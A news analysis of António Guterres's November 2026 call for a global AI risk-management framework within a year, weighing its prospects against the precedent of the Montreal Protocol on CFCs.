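At a summit in Barbados on November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries also needed common methods for checking risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

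Institutions have made some preparations for AI. A UN scientific panel warned in June that AI was outpacing governments' ability to adapt, and countries held their first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. Regulators would also have few frontier AI companies to oversee, perhaps fewer than made CFCs.

The Montreal negotiators had advantages that Guterres lacks. They could count tonnes of CFCs, whereas researchers still disagree about what a point on an AI index means. Producers expected to sell substitutes, but a company that gives up a more capable model may have nothing comparable to offer. American diplomats also pushed hard for the ozone treaty, while the Trump administration prefers bilateral deals on AI, according to Chatham House. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports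 that in September the president had technology executives sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation.

Guterres cannot compel any country to take part, and his term ends on December 31, so his successor will have to work toward the deadline. Even the Vienna agreement of 1985, which set no limits on CFCs, took more than three years to negotiate. An AI agreement reached within a year would probably have to be about as modest. Sharing reports of serious incidents and near misses, which Guterres also asked for, is a plausible start because countries could do it before they agree on how to measure a model's danger.
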